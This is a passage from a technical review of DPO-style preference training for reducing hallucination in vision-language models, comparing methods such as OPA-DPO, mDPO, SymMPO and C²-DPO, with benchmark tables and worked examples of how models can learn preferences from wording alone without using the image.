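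Yang and colleagues go further, arguing that training can never reach an answer whose probability under the reference model approaches zero, because any model that gives it a positive probability has a KL divergence approaching infinity. In practice, a language model gives every string some probability, so the KL penalty is finite. Moving half the probability to the person's answer in the example would incur a penalty of about 0.97, nearly as large as the reward for a correct answer. Whether an answer counts as "on-policy" is also a matter of degree. A 60-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 50% has a total probability of about 10^−18, so no single threshold suits answers of every length.

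Their second argument is that, during training, DPO can almost stop learning from a pair while the model is still very unlikely to produce the chosen answer. DPO weights each pair by σ(implicit reward of the rejected answer − implicit reward of the chosen answer), which is 0.5 at the start. Suppose the chosen answer was written by a person, and training raises its log-probability from −100 to −50 nats while the rejected answer's log-probability doesn't change. With β = 0.1, the margin is now 5 and the weight has fallen to 0.7%, so the pair contributes almost nothing. But the model still gives the chosen answer a probability of only about 2 × 10^−22, so in practice it will never write it.

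Yang and colleagues checked this on 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised. Ordinary DPO barely changed the average log-probability of their tokens.

### Fine-tuning on the corrections first

Their method, OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment DPO), makes the corrections likely before DPO begins. It uses 4,800 prompts and images from the RLAIF-V data, in four steps:

1. The model being trained answers each prompt.
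2. GPT-4V compares the answer with the image and with the preferred answer from the RLAIF-V data, which serves as an approximate reference answer. It rates how badly each sentence hallucinates, labels the type of error and corrects false sentences with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected and the reference answers makes both more probable. The resulting model becomes the new reference model.
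4. DPO then trains the model to prefer both of these answers to its original one. The loss has two further terms, one that contrasts the image with a partly masked copy and one that discourages the chosen answers from becoming less probable.

Yang and colleagues tested the stages separately on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Training | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination (%) | AMBER object coverage (%) | Object HalBench responses with a hallucination (%) |
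|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning only (steps 1–3) | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 |
| DPO without the fine-tuning | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| OPA-DPO | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 |
| RLAIF-V, 16,000 examples | 16.2 | 50.4 | 16.0 |

Adding the fine-tuning step roughly halved hallucination compared with DPO alone, and the effect was similar in the 13-billion-parameter model. This step also accounted for most of the divergence from the original model. On the 200 revised answers, the average KL divergence was 0.039 after DPO alone, 0.276 after fine-tuning and 0.371 after both. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the on-policy effect, because the better model was also trained for two extra passes on good answers.

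OPA-DPO did worse on some measures. RLAIF-V scored higher on MMHal-Bench, at 3.00 against 2.83. On POPE's adversarial questions, OPA-DPO lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 82.6% because the model answered "yes" less often. The model's descriptions also covered fewer of the objects present. GPT-4V's corrections sometimes contained hallucinations, which the model would then have learned during fine-tuning.

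### Letting the model write both answers

In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) took both answers in each pair from the model being trained and tried to ensure that the chosen one contained no hallucinations. They turned Qwen2-VL-7B, an open VLM, into a classifier that estimates the probability that an answer contains any hallucination. Its 8,400 training labels came from DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model that was given object labels and a reference answer in place of the image. The classifier agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of held-out answers, but this does not measure how often DeepSeek-V3 was right.

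Training had two rounds. The first used reference answers as the chosen ones and the model's own hallucinated answers as the rejected ones, partly to teach the model to write longer answers. In the second, the model answered each prompt five times. The answer least likely to contain a hallucination became the chosen one, and the answer most likely to contain one became the rejected one. If the classifier labelled all five answers clean or all five hallucinated, the prompt was dropped.

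The second round also gave more weight to pairs that the model was unsure about. The weight comes from a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties:

weight = p(tie) + 2/(ν + 1), with ν = 3

It is 1 when the two implicit rewards are equal and falls towards 0.5 as they move apart in either direction. The model has little left to learn from a pair it already ranks correctly, and a pair it ranks very wrongly may be mislabelled.

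On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of Object HalBench responses with a hallucinated object fell from 55.0% to 48.7% after the first round and 12.3% after the second. Without the special weights, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the weights made little difference. Replacing the model's own chosen answers with reference answers in the second round, again without the weights, raised the rate to 24.3%. This is the most direct test of the on-policy argument, because the prompts and the rejected answers stayed the same. Keeping the prompts that the filter would have removed nearly doubled the data, but the rate was 19.0%, so clean labels also matter.

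The paper's theory is weaker than this experiment. Yu, Xu and colleagues argue that if a wrong word dominates the model's predictions, it will still dominate after off-policy training. But their proof uses the loss for supervised fine-tuning, not DPO, and compares the wrong word only with words other than the one being taught. The proof therefore leaves open whether the correct word in the training answer overtakes the wrong one.

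*P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses the model's own answers, but makes them differ by changing what the model sees. It targets cases where the model attends to the right part of the image and still answers wrongly. The method finds the important region with an attention map, which shows the parts of the image that most influence the answer. The model writes the chosen answer with an extra crop of that region, and the rejected answer with the region partly erased.

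A second kind of pair targets sensitivity to noise. The rejected answer comes from a noisy image, and the chosen answer comes from the clean image, using a decoding method that favours words whose scores drop when the noise is added. A filter removes pairs with clumsy text or a log-probability difference outside a set range, but no judge checks whether the chosen answer is true.

Zhang and colleagues compared these pairs with the human-corrected pairs of RLHF-V, using the same prompts. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination was 36.4% before training, 34.5% after DPO on the human pairs and 26.7% with P2-DPO. The figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, were 29.0%, 29.3% and 24.9%. But their ablation table gives 29.3% for the complete method on LLaVA, so the advantage may be smaller. Both P2-DPO results for LLaVA are far above the 11.6% of OPA-DPO, which suggests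 that unchecked on-policy answers are not enough.

### Apple's controlled comparison

These methods differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences help. In the Apple study *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) therefore applied many kinds of training to one model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, which is stronger than LLaVA-1.5-7B. They first compared three ways of using the same prompts and images. Offline DPO used the published pairs. In online DPO, the model wrote two new answers during training, and the 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6 picked the better one. Mixed DPO drew on each source half the time.

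Amirloo and colleagues also changed MMHal-Bench because, in a manual check, they disagreed with about a fifth of the text-only judge's scores. In their version, called MMHal-V below, GPT-4o also receives the image.

| Prompts from | Training | POPE | MMHal-V | LLaVA-Bench | Object coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1 |
| POVID | Offline | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.6 | 73.5 |
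| POVID | Online | 86.5 | 2.94 | 82.6 | 68.5 |
| POVID | Mixed | 88.0 | 3.10 | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| RLHF-V | Offline | 83.9 | 3.26 | 70.6 | 64.3 |
| RLHF-V | Online | 85.4 | 3.27 | 79.7 | 68.1 |
| RLHF-V | Mixed | 85.6 | 3.16 | 78.5 | 67.8 |

Small differences here may be noise, since another table in the study gives the untrained model 79.0 on LLaVA-Bench. With POVID, mixing kept most of the benefits of both sources. With RLHF-V, online training nearly matched or beat offline training on every measure, so adding the offline pairs helped little. The judge also mattered. When LLaVA-1.6-7B judged its own answers to the POVID prompts, the MMHal-V score was 2.72, no better than without training.

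The RLHF-V results complicate the argument for on-policy data. Other models wrote the RLHF-V answers and people corrected them. Offline training on these answers improved the MMHal-V score as much as online training did, but the LLaVA-Bench score dropped by about ten points.

Amirloo and colleagues then cut each dataset to 5,000 pairs. At this size, the model trained on RLHF-V scored 3.35 on MMHal-V, compared with 3.00 for VLFeedback and 2.93 for POVID. More data had mixed effects. Training on all 80,000 VLFeedback examples raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 83.1 to 90.6 but lowered POPE from 86.3 to 81.8. None of these runs beat the model without preference training on MM-Vet.

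To find out which part of a pair matters, one study started from 5,000 VLFeedback pairs and replaced each rejected answer with a copy of the chosen one into which GPT-4 had inserted plausible errors. The MMHal-V score rose from 3.00 to 3.33, but MM-Vet fell from 43.2 to 38.0. Prompts that the model had already seen in fine-tuning worked about as well on LLaVA-Bench as new ones. Chosen answers from GPT-4V were no better than those from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a weaker model than LLaVA-1.6, the one being trained (3.02 and 3.01 on MMHal-V, 86.8 and 88.6 on LLaVA-Bench). This fits the on-policy argument, since answers from an older model of the same family are probably closer to what LLaVA-1.6 would write, but nobody measured how likely LLaVA-1.6 was to produce them.

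The errors have to be believable. Results got worse when a weaker language model inserted the errors, or when the rejected answer contained an obvious marker, such as a statement that the answer was wrong. The model can then distinguish the two answers without the picture, as with the first HA-DPO pairs.

Reward models showed the same weakness. Amirloo and colleagues trained one on POVID, starting from LLaVA-1.5-7B. It scored the chosen answer higher in 99% of held-out POVID pairs but only 24% of RLHF-V pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model trained on RLHF-V was 86% accurate on its own data and 12% accurate on POVID. The unedited answer is the chosen one in POVID but usually the rejected one in RLHF-V, so the reward models had probably learned to recognise edited text. Reinforcement learning collapsed with a POVID-trained reward model. It was stable with one trained on VLFeedback,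 but did not reliably beat DPO.

### Rejected answers from a hidden image

Amirloo and colleagues tried to produce believable errors without GPT-4. Their method, Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling (BDHS), hides most of the image from the model, so that it has to fall back on its language prior. It works in three steps:

1. It blocks attention to a random 99% of the vectors that represent the image. LLaVA-1.6 encodes an image with a lot of repetition, so hiding less has a weaker effect.
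2. It cuts every sentence of the chosen answer at a random point and has the model complete it. The model always sees the correct earlier sentences, which keeps the rejected answer close to the chosen one. If a sentence begins with "yes" or "no", the method swaps the word half the time.
3. It compares the two answers with a model that measures similarity of meaning. If they are too similar, it tries again, up to five times in total. The last attempt is written without the chosen answer as a guide.

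The design addresses three problems with POVID's noisy images. The right amount of noise varies from picture to picture. With a lot of noise, the model tends to mention blur in its output, which is not the kind of error it makes on clear images. Its token-by-token guesses can also produce nonsense such as "Elizabeth Ben clock tower", which mixes "Elizabeth Tower" and "Big Ben". The model was already unlikely to generate such a phrase, so lowering the phrase's probability further teaches it little.

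In tests with 5,000 POVID examples, adding POVID's noisy-image answers to GPT-4V's false answers lowered the MMHal-V score from 2.93 to 2.64. Zhou and colleagues had found that the noisy images helped, but they tested LLaVA-1.5. The offline version of BDHS, used alone, raised object coverage from 68.1% to 75.6% and the LLaVA-Bench score from 80.9 to 86.3. It made answers fuller but not more accurate on MMHal-V, where it scored 2.71, slightly below the untrained model's 2.75. The MMHal-V score rose to 2.99 only when BDHS generated new rejected answers throughout training.

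### Easy and difficult pairs

Even within one dataset, the preferred and rejected answers are much easier to tell apart in some pairs than in others. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) studied this with 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers came from weakened images or from errors that a language model inserted. They held out a tenth of the pairs, sorted them into four groups by difficulty and tracked their implicit rewards during training. Rewards rose fastest in the easiest group and lagged throughout in the hardest. Qiu and colleagues conclude that DPO overfits to easy pairs, which could explain why it often damages a model's general abilities.

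They estimate difficulty with two existing models. CLIP measures how much better the chosen answer matches the image than the rejected one does. LLaVA-1.5-7B measures how much more probable it finds the chosen answer. A large gap means an easy pair. The method converts each gap to a score between 0 and 1 and averages the two scores, giving more weight to whichever model more often favours the chosen answer. Adding 1 gives a factor b between 1 and 2, which enters the loss as

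loss = −log σ( b · (implicit reward of y_w − implicit reward of y_l) )

A larger b makes the loss on an easy pair level off sooner. At the start of training, a pair with b = 2 counts twice as much as one with b = 1. Once the margin passes about 0.88, it counts less, and at a margin of 3 it counts only about a tenth as much.

LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 36.4% of its AMBER descriptions before training, 35.7% after standard DPO and 28.0% after DA-DPO. Its accuracy on GQA, a test of reasoning about images, fell from 62.0% to 45.3% with standard DPO but only to 59.8% with DA-DPO. Another group had released the standard DPO model, so other differences in training may have contributed to the gaps between the two methods. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a newer model, DA-DPO also reduced hallucination more than DPO did, but both methods lowered object coverage and the LLaVA-Bench score.

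Deleting the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of pairs did not consistently improve results. Training on only the hardest quarter was not clearly best either. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some of the rejected answers in that quarter were correct.

### How far the results can be compared

The studies agree most strongly that the chosen answer does not need to come from a stronger model. Apple's comparison of GPT-4V with LLaVA-1.5 and the replacement test by Yu, Xu and colleagues both support this. The studies also agree that crude errors make poor rejected answers.

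The studies agree less about how difficult pairs should be. Zhang and colleagues see it as an advantage that the base model already tends to prefer the chosen answer in their pairs, whereas in RLHF-V pairs it more often prefers the rejected one. Under Qiu and colleagues' measure, a strong preference for the chosen answer makes a pair easy, so it gets less weight. The most useful pairs may lie in between, where the model could write either answer but does not yet reliably favour the true one. No study has tested this directly across datasets.

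Comparing scores across papers can't show which preference pairs teach the model most. Before preference training, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 1.97 on MMHal-Bench in one of these papers, 2.01 in two and 2.19 in another. For POVID, Yang and colleagues report hallucinations in 34.3% of AMBER descriptions, while Yu, Xu and colleagues report 28.6%. That gap is larger than the one between OPA-DPO and RLAIF-V. Apple's results can't be ranked against the others because they come from a stronger base model and, on MMHal-V, from a judge that sees the image.

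## Why can a model learn preferences without using the image?

In the preference pairs described so far, the image is supposed to determine which answer is better. A model trained with DPO might still learn to favour the better answers from their wording alone. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MDPO* by removing the images.

### Training with the images removed

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open VLM, with DPO on 10,000 pairs from the Silkie data. They then repeated the training with every image removed, leaving only the questions and answers. On MMHal-Bench, where both models were given the images, the model trained without images scored about as well as the other, or slightly better. Wang and colleagues concluded that DPO had taught Bunny an unconditional preference, meaning a preference between answers learned without using the image.

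The experiment covers one model with three billion parameters, one dataset and one small benchmark. DPO with images had raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so removing the images could undo only a small gain. Most of that gain came from one category, the 12 questions about a scene's environment, where the score rose by 2.0. The score fell by 0.67 on questions about attributes and by 0.75 on comparisons. Two models can also reach the same average by improving on different questions.

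Another of their results fits the same explanation. Training Bunny on more pairs with DPO did not improve its score, but more data did help mDPO, which adds pairs that differ only in the image. Evidence that DPO improves the vision encoder itself counts against this explanation (see "Do tuned models see better?").

How much a model can learn without images also depends on the task. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) describes a similar control for reinforcement learning that replaced every training image with a grey canvas. On Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, training this way produced much of the improvement that real images gave, but on the study's own task it produced almost none.

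### Two ways to lower the same loss

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, show how a preference can form without the image by splitting the model's preference into two parts. Let v be the image and q the question, which together make up the input x. For any answer y,

log π(y | v, q) = log π(y | q) + ℓ(y)

ℓ(y) = log( π(y | v, q) / π(y | q) )

The first term is how probable the model finds the answer from the question alone, and ℓ(y) is how much the image adds. The margin between the chosen and the rejected answer then splits in the same way:

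log π(y_w | v, q) − log π(y_l | v, q) = T + I

T = log π(y_w | q) − log π(y_l | q)

I = ℓ(y_w) − ℓ(y_l)

In the earlier example of a picture of a knife and a plate, suppose the text alone favours the answer with "fork" by 3 nats, so T is −3, and the image favours the answer with "plate" by 5 nats, so I is 5. The margin is then 2, and the model assigns the correct answer about seven times the probability of the wrong one.

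DPO measures change from the reference model, so the reference model's own T and I have to be subtracted:

loss = −log σ( β · (change in T + change in I) )

The loss depends only on the sum. In an invented example with β = 0.1, very different kinds of learning give the same result:

| Change in text part (nats) | Change in image part (nats) | β × sum | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
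| 20 | 0 | 2 | 0.127 |
| 0 | 20 | 2 | 0.127 |
| 30 | −10 | 2 | 0.127 |

In the second row the image contributes nothing to the improvement. In the last row the model relies on the image less than it did before training, and the loss is just as low.

In long answers, a text-only change of 20 nats requires only a small change to each token. If both answers have 60 tokens, the model can produce it by making each token of the chosen answer about 18% more probable and each token of the rejected one about 15% less probable. A general shift in writing style could do that. The pair's weight in training would then have dropped from 0.5 to about 0.12, leaving less than a quarter of the initial incentive to use the image.

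Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, make the same argument about VLMs that read microscope slides of tissue. Even when two answers are about the same slide, the question alone makes one more likely than the other, so DPO can lower its loss without using the image. They don't consider it a mistake to have such expectations, since knowing how common a disease is helps a pathologist. But when a model gets better at learning these frequencies, it can look as if it is learning to read slides.

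The decomposition holds for any model, so it can't show which route DPO takes in practice. That depends partly on the data. Suppose the training set also contains a picture of a knife and a fork, with the same two answers and the labels reversed. A text-only preference of 20 nats would then give a loss of 0.127 on one pair and 2.127 on the other. The average is 1.127, above the initial 0.693, so DPO could lower the loss only by using the images. None of the datasets described so far has this design.

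### Which cues give the answer away?

The chosen and rejected answers often differ in length or style, and planted errors can be recognisable as such. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured how far such cues go. They trained reward models on three preference datasets, starting from InternVL2-8B, an open VLM, and tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset. Some of the reward models never saw an image. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the chosen answer got the higher score:

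| Images in training | Images in the test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

The reward models picked the chosen answer almost as often without images as with them. The last row gives the strongest evidence, because those models had images throughout training and could have learned to rely on them, yet their accuracy fell by only 2.8 points on average when the images were removed for the test. VLFeedback is the expanded version of the Silkie data, so this result also helps to explain why Bunny's performance dropped so little when it trained without images.

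Length is the simplest cue. The chosen answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs and 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs, but in only 31.5% of POVID pairs. When Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the test pairs for length, the text-only models became only slightly less accurate, so there must be other cues. In POVID, the planted errors seem to be one such cue. GPT-4V often added details that had nothing to do with the question, and a model can learn to penalise irrelevant detail whether or not it is true. In one example, small edits to the wording of both answers made the reward models fail, with or without the image.

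These cues don't carry over well to other datasets. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on pairs from the training dataset and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. On these other pairs, the reward models given images were on average 39.5 percentage points less accurate when a text-only model was wrong than when it was right. This fits the Apple experiments, in which a reward model trained on POVID did much worse than chance on RLHF-V.

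To reduce the reliance on text, Li, Wen and colleagues trained a text-only reward model alongside the main one and used it to weight each pair:

weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + loss with the image)

If the text-only loss is 0.1 and the loss with the image is 0.3, the pair gets a weight of 0.25. If the text-only loss is 0.9 instead, the weight is 0.75. Pairs that the model can judge from the text alone therefore count for less. Accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training dataset fell by 1.2 points. The gain suggests that the text cues were a cause of the poor transfer.

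A reward model differs from a VLM trained with DPO, but both learn from the same kind of loss, so the VLM can use the cues too. Li, Wen and colleagues suggest that models use these cues because networks learn easy features first, and an image has far more detail to sort through than a short text.

*Same Reward, Different Skills* compares models trained on real images with and without captions in the prompt. The captions often let the models work out the answer from text. When tested later with the image alone, the models trained with captions had improved by 0.120, compared with 0.323 for those trained without them. The text shortcut reduced what the models learned from the images, even though the images were present throughout training. The training method was reinforcement learning, so the size of the effect may differ for DPO.

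In their P²-DPO paper, Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that pairs made by correcting or corrupting text have a further problem. The two answers draw on much the same visual evidence, so their effects on the parts of the network that handle vision largely cancel. This argument is less convincing, and they describe part of it as heuristic. If the answers are "a knife and a plate" and "a knife and a fork", the effects of the shared words cancel in the text part of the network too, which leaves the effect of the one word that the image could settle.

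### Does DPO make a model more sensitive to the image?

Feng and colleagues looked for signs of the problem inside LLaVA. They used 200 samples of intact images and images with key content removed, and took the language model's vector for the last token as a summary of each image. The vectors for the two kinds of image already largely overlapped in the original model, and they still did after DPO.

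*CHiP* (2025) describes a similar analysis that also includes text. After DPO, LLaVA's vectors for correct and hallucinated descriptions were distinguishable, but a gap remained between the vectors for images and those for their descriptions. One would expect this if DPO mostly taught the model to tell kinds of text apart.

However, overlap between two groups is weak evidence about individual images. People's heights with and without shoes overlap almost completely, although every person is taller in shoes. Similarly, each vector could shift noticeably when the image loses its key content, even if the two groups still occupy the same region.

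Feng and colleagues also give two theorems about what they call visual insensitivity. If the margin between two answers barely changes when the image loses its key content, then the image part of the margin has barely changed, because the text part is the same for both images. If the damaged image also hardly affects the probability of any answer, then the intact image can't contribute much to the margin either. Both theorems follow from the decomposition by simple arithmetic. They describe a visually insensitive model but don't show that DPO produces one.

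Their remedy, PEA-DPO, adds a second comparison to DPO, with the same answer but a different image. It trains the model to assign the chosen answer a higher probability with the original image than with a damaged copy. The method masks a random 9% of the image, repeats this 30 times and keeps the copy with the lowest CLIP similarity to the original. The version that Feng and colleagues tested uses no reference model. It scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, and a comparison stops contributing to the loss once its margin reaches a set target.

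Training used 13,000 images with preference pairs from the RLAIF-V data. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of Object HalBench responses with a hallucinated object fell from 53.6% to 4.3%, and the MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.11 to 3.02. Object coverage on AMBER fell from 51.0% to 46.7%, so part of the improvement may come from more cautious descriptions.

Most of the gain did not depend on the new image comparison. Without it, the MMHal-Bench score was 2.81, and the share of false object mentions on AMBER was 2.5%, compared with 1.9% for the full method and 7.8% before training. With the image comparison alone, the figures were 2.44 and 4.2%. So ordinary pairs of answers can greatly reduce hallucination, at least with this modified loss. These benchmarks can't show whether they do so by making the model use the image or by teaching it safer writing habits.

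### C²-DPO: does a caption strengthen the preference?

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, tried to measure how much a learned preference depends on part of the input. In their training data, each example has an image v, a question q, a preference pair and an accurate caption c that describes the image. The caption is part of the prompt. Let M be the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The Contextual Preference Gain (CPG) is the amount by which the caption raises M:

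CPG = M(v, q, c) − M(v, q)

A positive value means that the model prefers the correct answer more strongly when it has the caption.

Ko and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open VLM, with DPO and two of its variants. SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, while RDPO corrects for answer length. On 2,000 of the training examples, CPG values clustered near zero for all three models. Across a range of models, those with a higher CPG hallucinated less on Object HalBench and AMBER. They conclude that DPO leaves models "context-blind" because nothing in its loss rewards a larger margin when the model has more information.

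CPG measures how much training has added to the model's reliance on the caption, because the implicit reward measures change from the reference model. A model can therefore make good use of the caption and still have a CPG of zero. Suppose the caption strengthens the preference for the correct answer by 8 nats in both the reference model and the trained model. With β = 0.1, the CPG is then 0.1 × (8 − 8) = 0.

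The measurement also keeps the image in the input. A VLM that already extracts the caption's information from the image may gain little from the caption, so a low CPG could be compatible with good use of the image. The result is therefore indirect evidence about whether DPO trains models to use the image.

A model also doesn't need a high CPG to hallucinate less. Before training, 16.1% of Qwen2-VL-2B's responses on Object HalBench contained a hallucinated object. After DPO with captions, only 2.5% did, although CPG stayed near or below zero throughout training.

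C²-DPO, their method, adds two terms to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( M(v, q, c) ) − λ_c · log σ( CPG ) − λ_u · log σ( M(v, q) )

The first term is ordinary DPO with the caption. The second rewards a larger CPG. The second term alone would let the model raise CPG by getting worse without the caption, so the third trains it to prefer the correct answer in that case too. The coefficients λ_c and λ_u are between 0.3 and 0.5.

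The table gives the percentage of responses with a hallucination on each benchmark:

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Object HalBench | LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER | Qwen2-VL-2B, Object HalBench | Qwen2-VL-2B, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 35.5 | 16.1 | 35.5 |
| DPO without captions | 27.4 | 25.5 | 6.0 | 39.9 |
| DPO with captions | 5.9 | 14.9 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| DPO with captions and the CPG term | 5.9 | 15.0 | 3.5 | 18.6 |
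| C²-DPO | 4.8 | 13.8 | 1.6 | 16.1 |

Adding captions to the prompts made a much bigger difference than changing the loss. For Qwen2-VL-2B, C²-DPO lowered the share of responses with hallucinations on Object HalBench from 2.5% to 1.6%, which would be a difference of about three responses in a test of 300. The share of object mentions that were hallucinated fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a cut of 37.5%, although the paper's text gives 60%.

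The CPG term did not reduce hallucination by itself. Training on the same pairs without the caption as an extra term did not reduce it either, and raised Qwen2-VL-2B's hallucination rate on AMBER to 22.5%. Hallucination fell only when the two were combined. If a low CPG were the main cause of hallucination, one would expect the term that raises CPG to have some effect alone.

The full method did work with other losses. It lowered hallucination on AMBER from 17.8% to 14.4% with SimPO and from 38.7% to 29.0% with RDPO. When half of the caption text was masked at random during training, Qwen2-VL-2B hallucinated in 8.4% of its Object HalBench responses after C²-DPO, compared with 13.0% after DPO. Scores on ScienceQA, MM-Vet and TextVQA, three tests of general ability, were about the same as with DPO.

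Ko and colleagues also tried keeping the caption and contrasting the full input with one in which the image was missing or noisy. On Object HalBench this worked about as well as removing the caption, with rates of 1.6% and 1.7%. On AMBER the rates were 18.2% and 18.1%, slightly worse than the 17.5% for DPO with captions. They suggest that damaging the image weakens the contrast because it removes the main evidence the answer should rest on. Contrasting images worked better in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025), where pairs that varied the image beat pairs that varied the answer on a test of language priors.

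## How can training be made to depend on the image?

Standard DPO gives the model one image and two answers, so the model can lower its loss by learning which wording to prefer, without using the image. The simplest remedy is to give it one answer and two images. The wording is the same on both sides of this image-contrast pair, so the model can tell the sides apart only by using the image.

### mDPO: one answer with two images

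Wang and colleagues built mDPO on this idea. Each training example contains an ordinary preference pair for an image v and a question q, plus a second image v′, which is a crop of the original. A new term in the loss compares the chosen answer under the two images:

image term = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | v, q) / π_ref(y_w | v, q) ) − β log( π(y_w | v′, q) / π_ref(y_w | v′, q) ) )

The answer's log-probability splits into a text part and an image part. The text part is the same for both images, so it cancels when the two are compared. If training changes only the text part, the margin stays at zero and the loss from this term stays at 0.693, however strongly the model comes to prefer one wording to another.

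The term still leaves an unwanted option. The chosen answer can become less probable with both images, as long as it falls further with the crop. Standard DPO has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore added an anchor:

anchor term = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | v, q) / π_ref(y_w | v, q) ) − δ )

With δ at its usual value of zero, the anchor penalises any fall in the chosen answer's probability below its starting level. In the earlier DPO example, the loss was the same whether the chosen answer gained 5 nats and the rejected one lost 5, or the chosen answer lost 5 and the rejected one lost 15. With β = 0.1, the anchor term is 0.474 in the first case and 0.974 in the second, so training now favours the first.

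The full mDPO loss is the sum of standard DPO, the image term and the anchor. On MMHal-Bench, Bunny scored 2.96 with mDPO and 2.28 with standard DPO, while LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 2.39 and 2.14 respectively. Bunny's descriptions covered fewer of the objects in AMBER's images, so part of its gain may come from describing less. In the ablations, removing either new term made the results worse, and the image term mattered more than the anchor.

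It is unclear how much of the picture the crop keeps. Wang and colleagues describe "randomly cropping less than 20%" of the image, which could mean either removing or keeping less than a fifth of it. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RE-ALIGN*, take it to mean masking 20% of the visual tokens, which is closer to the first reading. If the crop only trims an edge, the knife and the plate are usually still visible, and the image term lowers the probability of an answer that is still true. If it keeps only a small fragment, the evidence is usually gone, but the model can recognise the fragment without checking what the answer says.

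### The partition functions no longer cancel

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object that the image term does not follow from the theory behind DPO. The partition function Z cancels only when both rewards have the same input. When the image changes, the difference between the two rewards is

r(v, q, y) − r(v′, q, y) = β log( π(y | v, q) / π_ref(y | v, q) ) − β log( π(y | v′, q) / π_ref(y | v′, q) ) + β log( Z(v, q) / Z(v′, q) )

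The last term remains, but mDPO omits it. Z is large when the reference model's usual answers to an image earn high rewards, so the term measures how much better the reference model does on one image than on the other.

An invented example shows that leaving it out can reverse a preference. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the crop shows just the rim of the plate, so it supports the correct answer less well than the original does. Let β be 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The last column gives the probabilities under the best possible model, according to the theory:

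| Image | Answer | Reward | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "a knife and a plate" | 2 | 0.90 | 0.985 |
| Original | "a knife and a fork" | 0 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Crop | "a knife and a plate" | 1 | 0.20 | 0.405 |
| Crop | "a knife and a fork" | 0 | 0.80 | 0.595 |

The correct answer's reward is 1 higher with the original than with the crop. But its log-probability rises by only 0.09 with the original, where its probability was already 90%, and by 0.70 with the crop, where it had more room to grow, a difference of −0.61. Adding the leftover, log(6.75/1.34) = 1.61, restores the true difference of 1. Without it, the image term gives the original a 35% chance of being the better match instead of the correct 73%, even though this model uses the image well, giving the correct answer 98.5% of the time with the original and 40.5% with the crop.

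The omission changes how strongly each pair updates the model, but never the direction of the update. Liu and colleagues show that the exact weight of a pair is σ(−(u + c)), where u is the margin that mDPO uses and c is the leftover. mDPO uses σ(−u) instead. In the example, the weight at the start of training should be 0.17, but mDPO sets it to 0.5. mDPO therefore weights a pair too heavily when the starting model performs much better with the original image, and too lightly when the opposite is true.

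Correcting the weights directly is difficult. Calculating Z takes too much computation, and Z cannot be inferred from preferences between answers, because adding a constant to every reward for one image changes Z but not those preferences. One could also argue that the image term does not need to be derived from DPO. Making an answer less probable when its evidence disappears is a sensible aim in itself, and only experiments can show how much harm the wrong weights do.

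### SymMPO: two images, each with its own answer

Liu and colleagues' own method, SymMPO, avoids the mismatch by giving the second image a correct answer too. If y is correct for v, and y′ is correct for v′, each answer can serve as the rejected one for the other image:

pair term = −log σ( r(v, y) − r(v, y′) ) − log σ( r(v′, y′) − r(v′, y) )

Here r is the implicit reward, and the question is the same throughout. Each bracket contains only one image, so the partition functions cancel. S-VCO (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four combinations but compares each answer across the two images, so the partition functions don't cancel in either comparison.

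The same two answers therefore appear twice with the labels reversed, which is the design that the earlier datasets lacked.

SymMPO also penalises the squared difference between the two margins. Liu and colleagues reason that two very similar images should produce similar margins. The term can also penalise shifts in the text-only preference. If training shifts this preference by T nats, one margin grows by T and the other shrinks by T, so their difference changes by 2T. If the image parts of the margins are equal, a shift of 20 nats adds 1,600 to the squared difference, or 0.16 to the loss after multiplying by the term's weight of 0.0001. However, the margins may differ for a good reason, such as one image being clearer.

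The complete loss adds standard DPO and an anchor for both correct answers. Training used 21,400 images with questions. To build the data, Liu and colleagues

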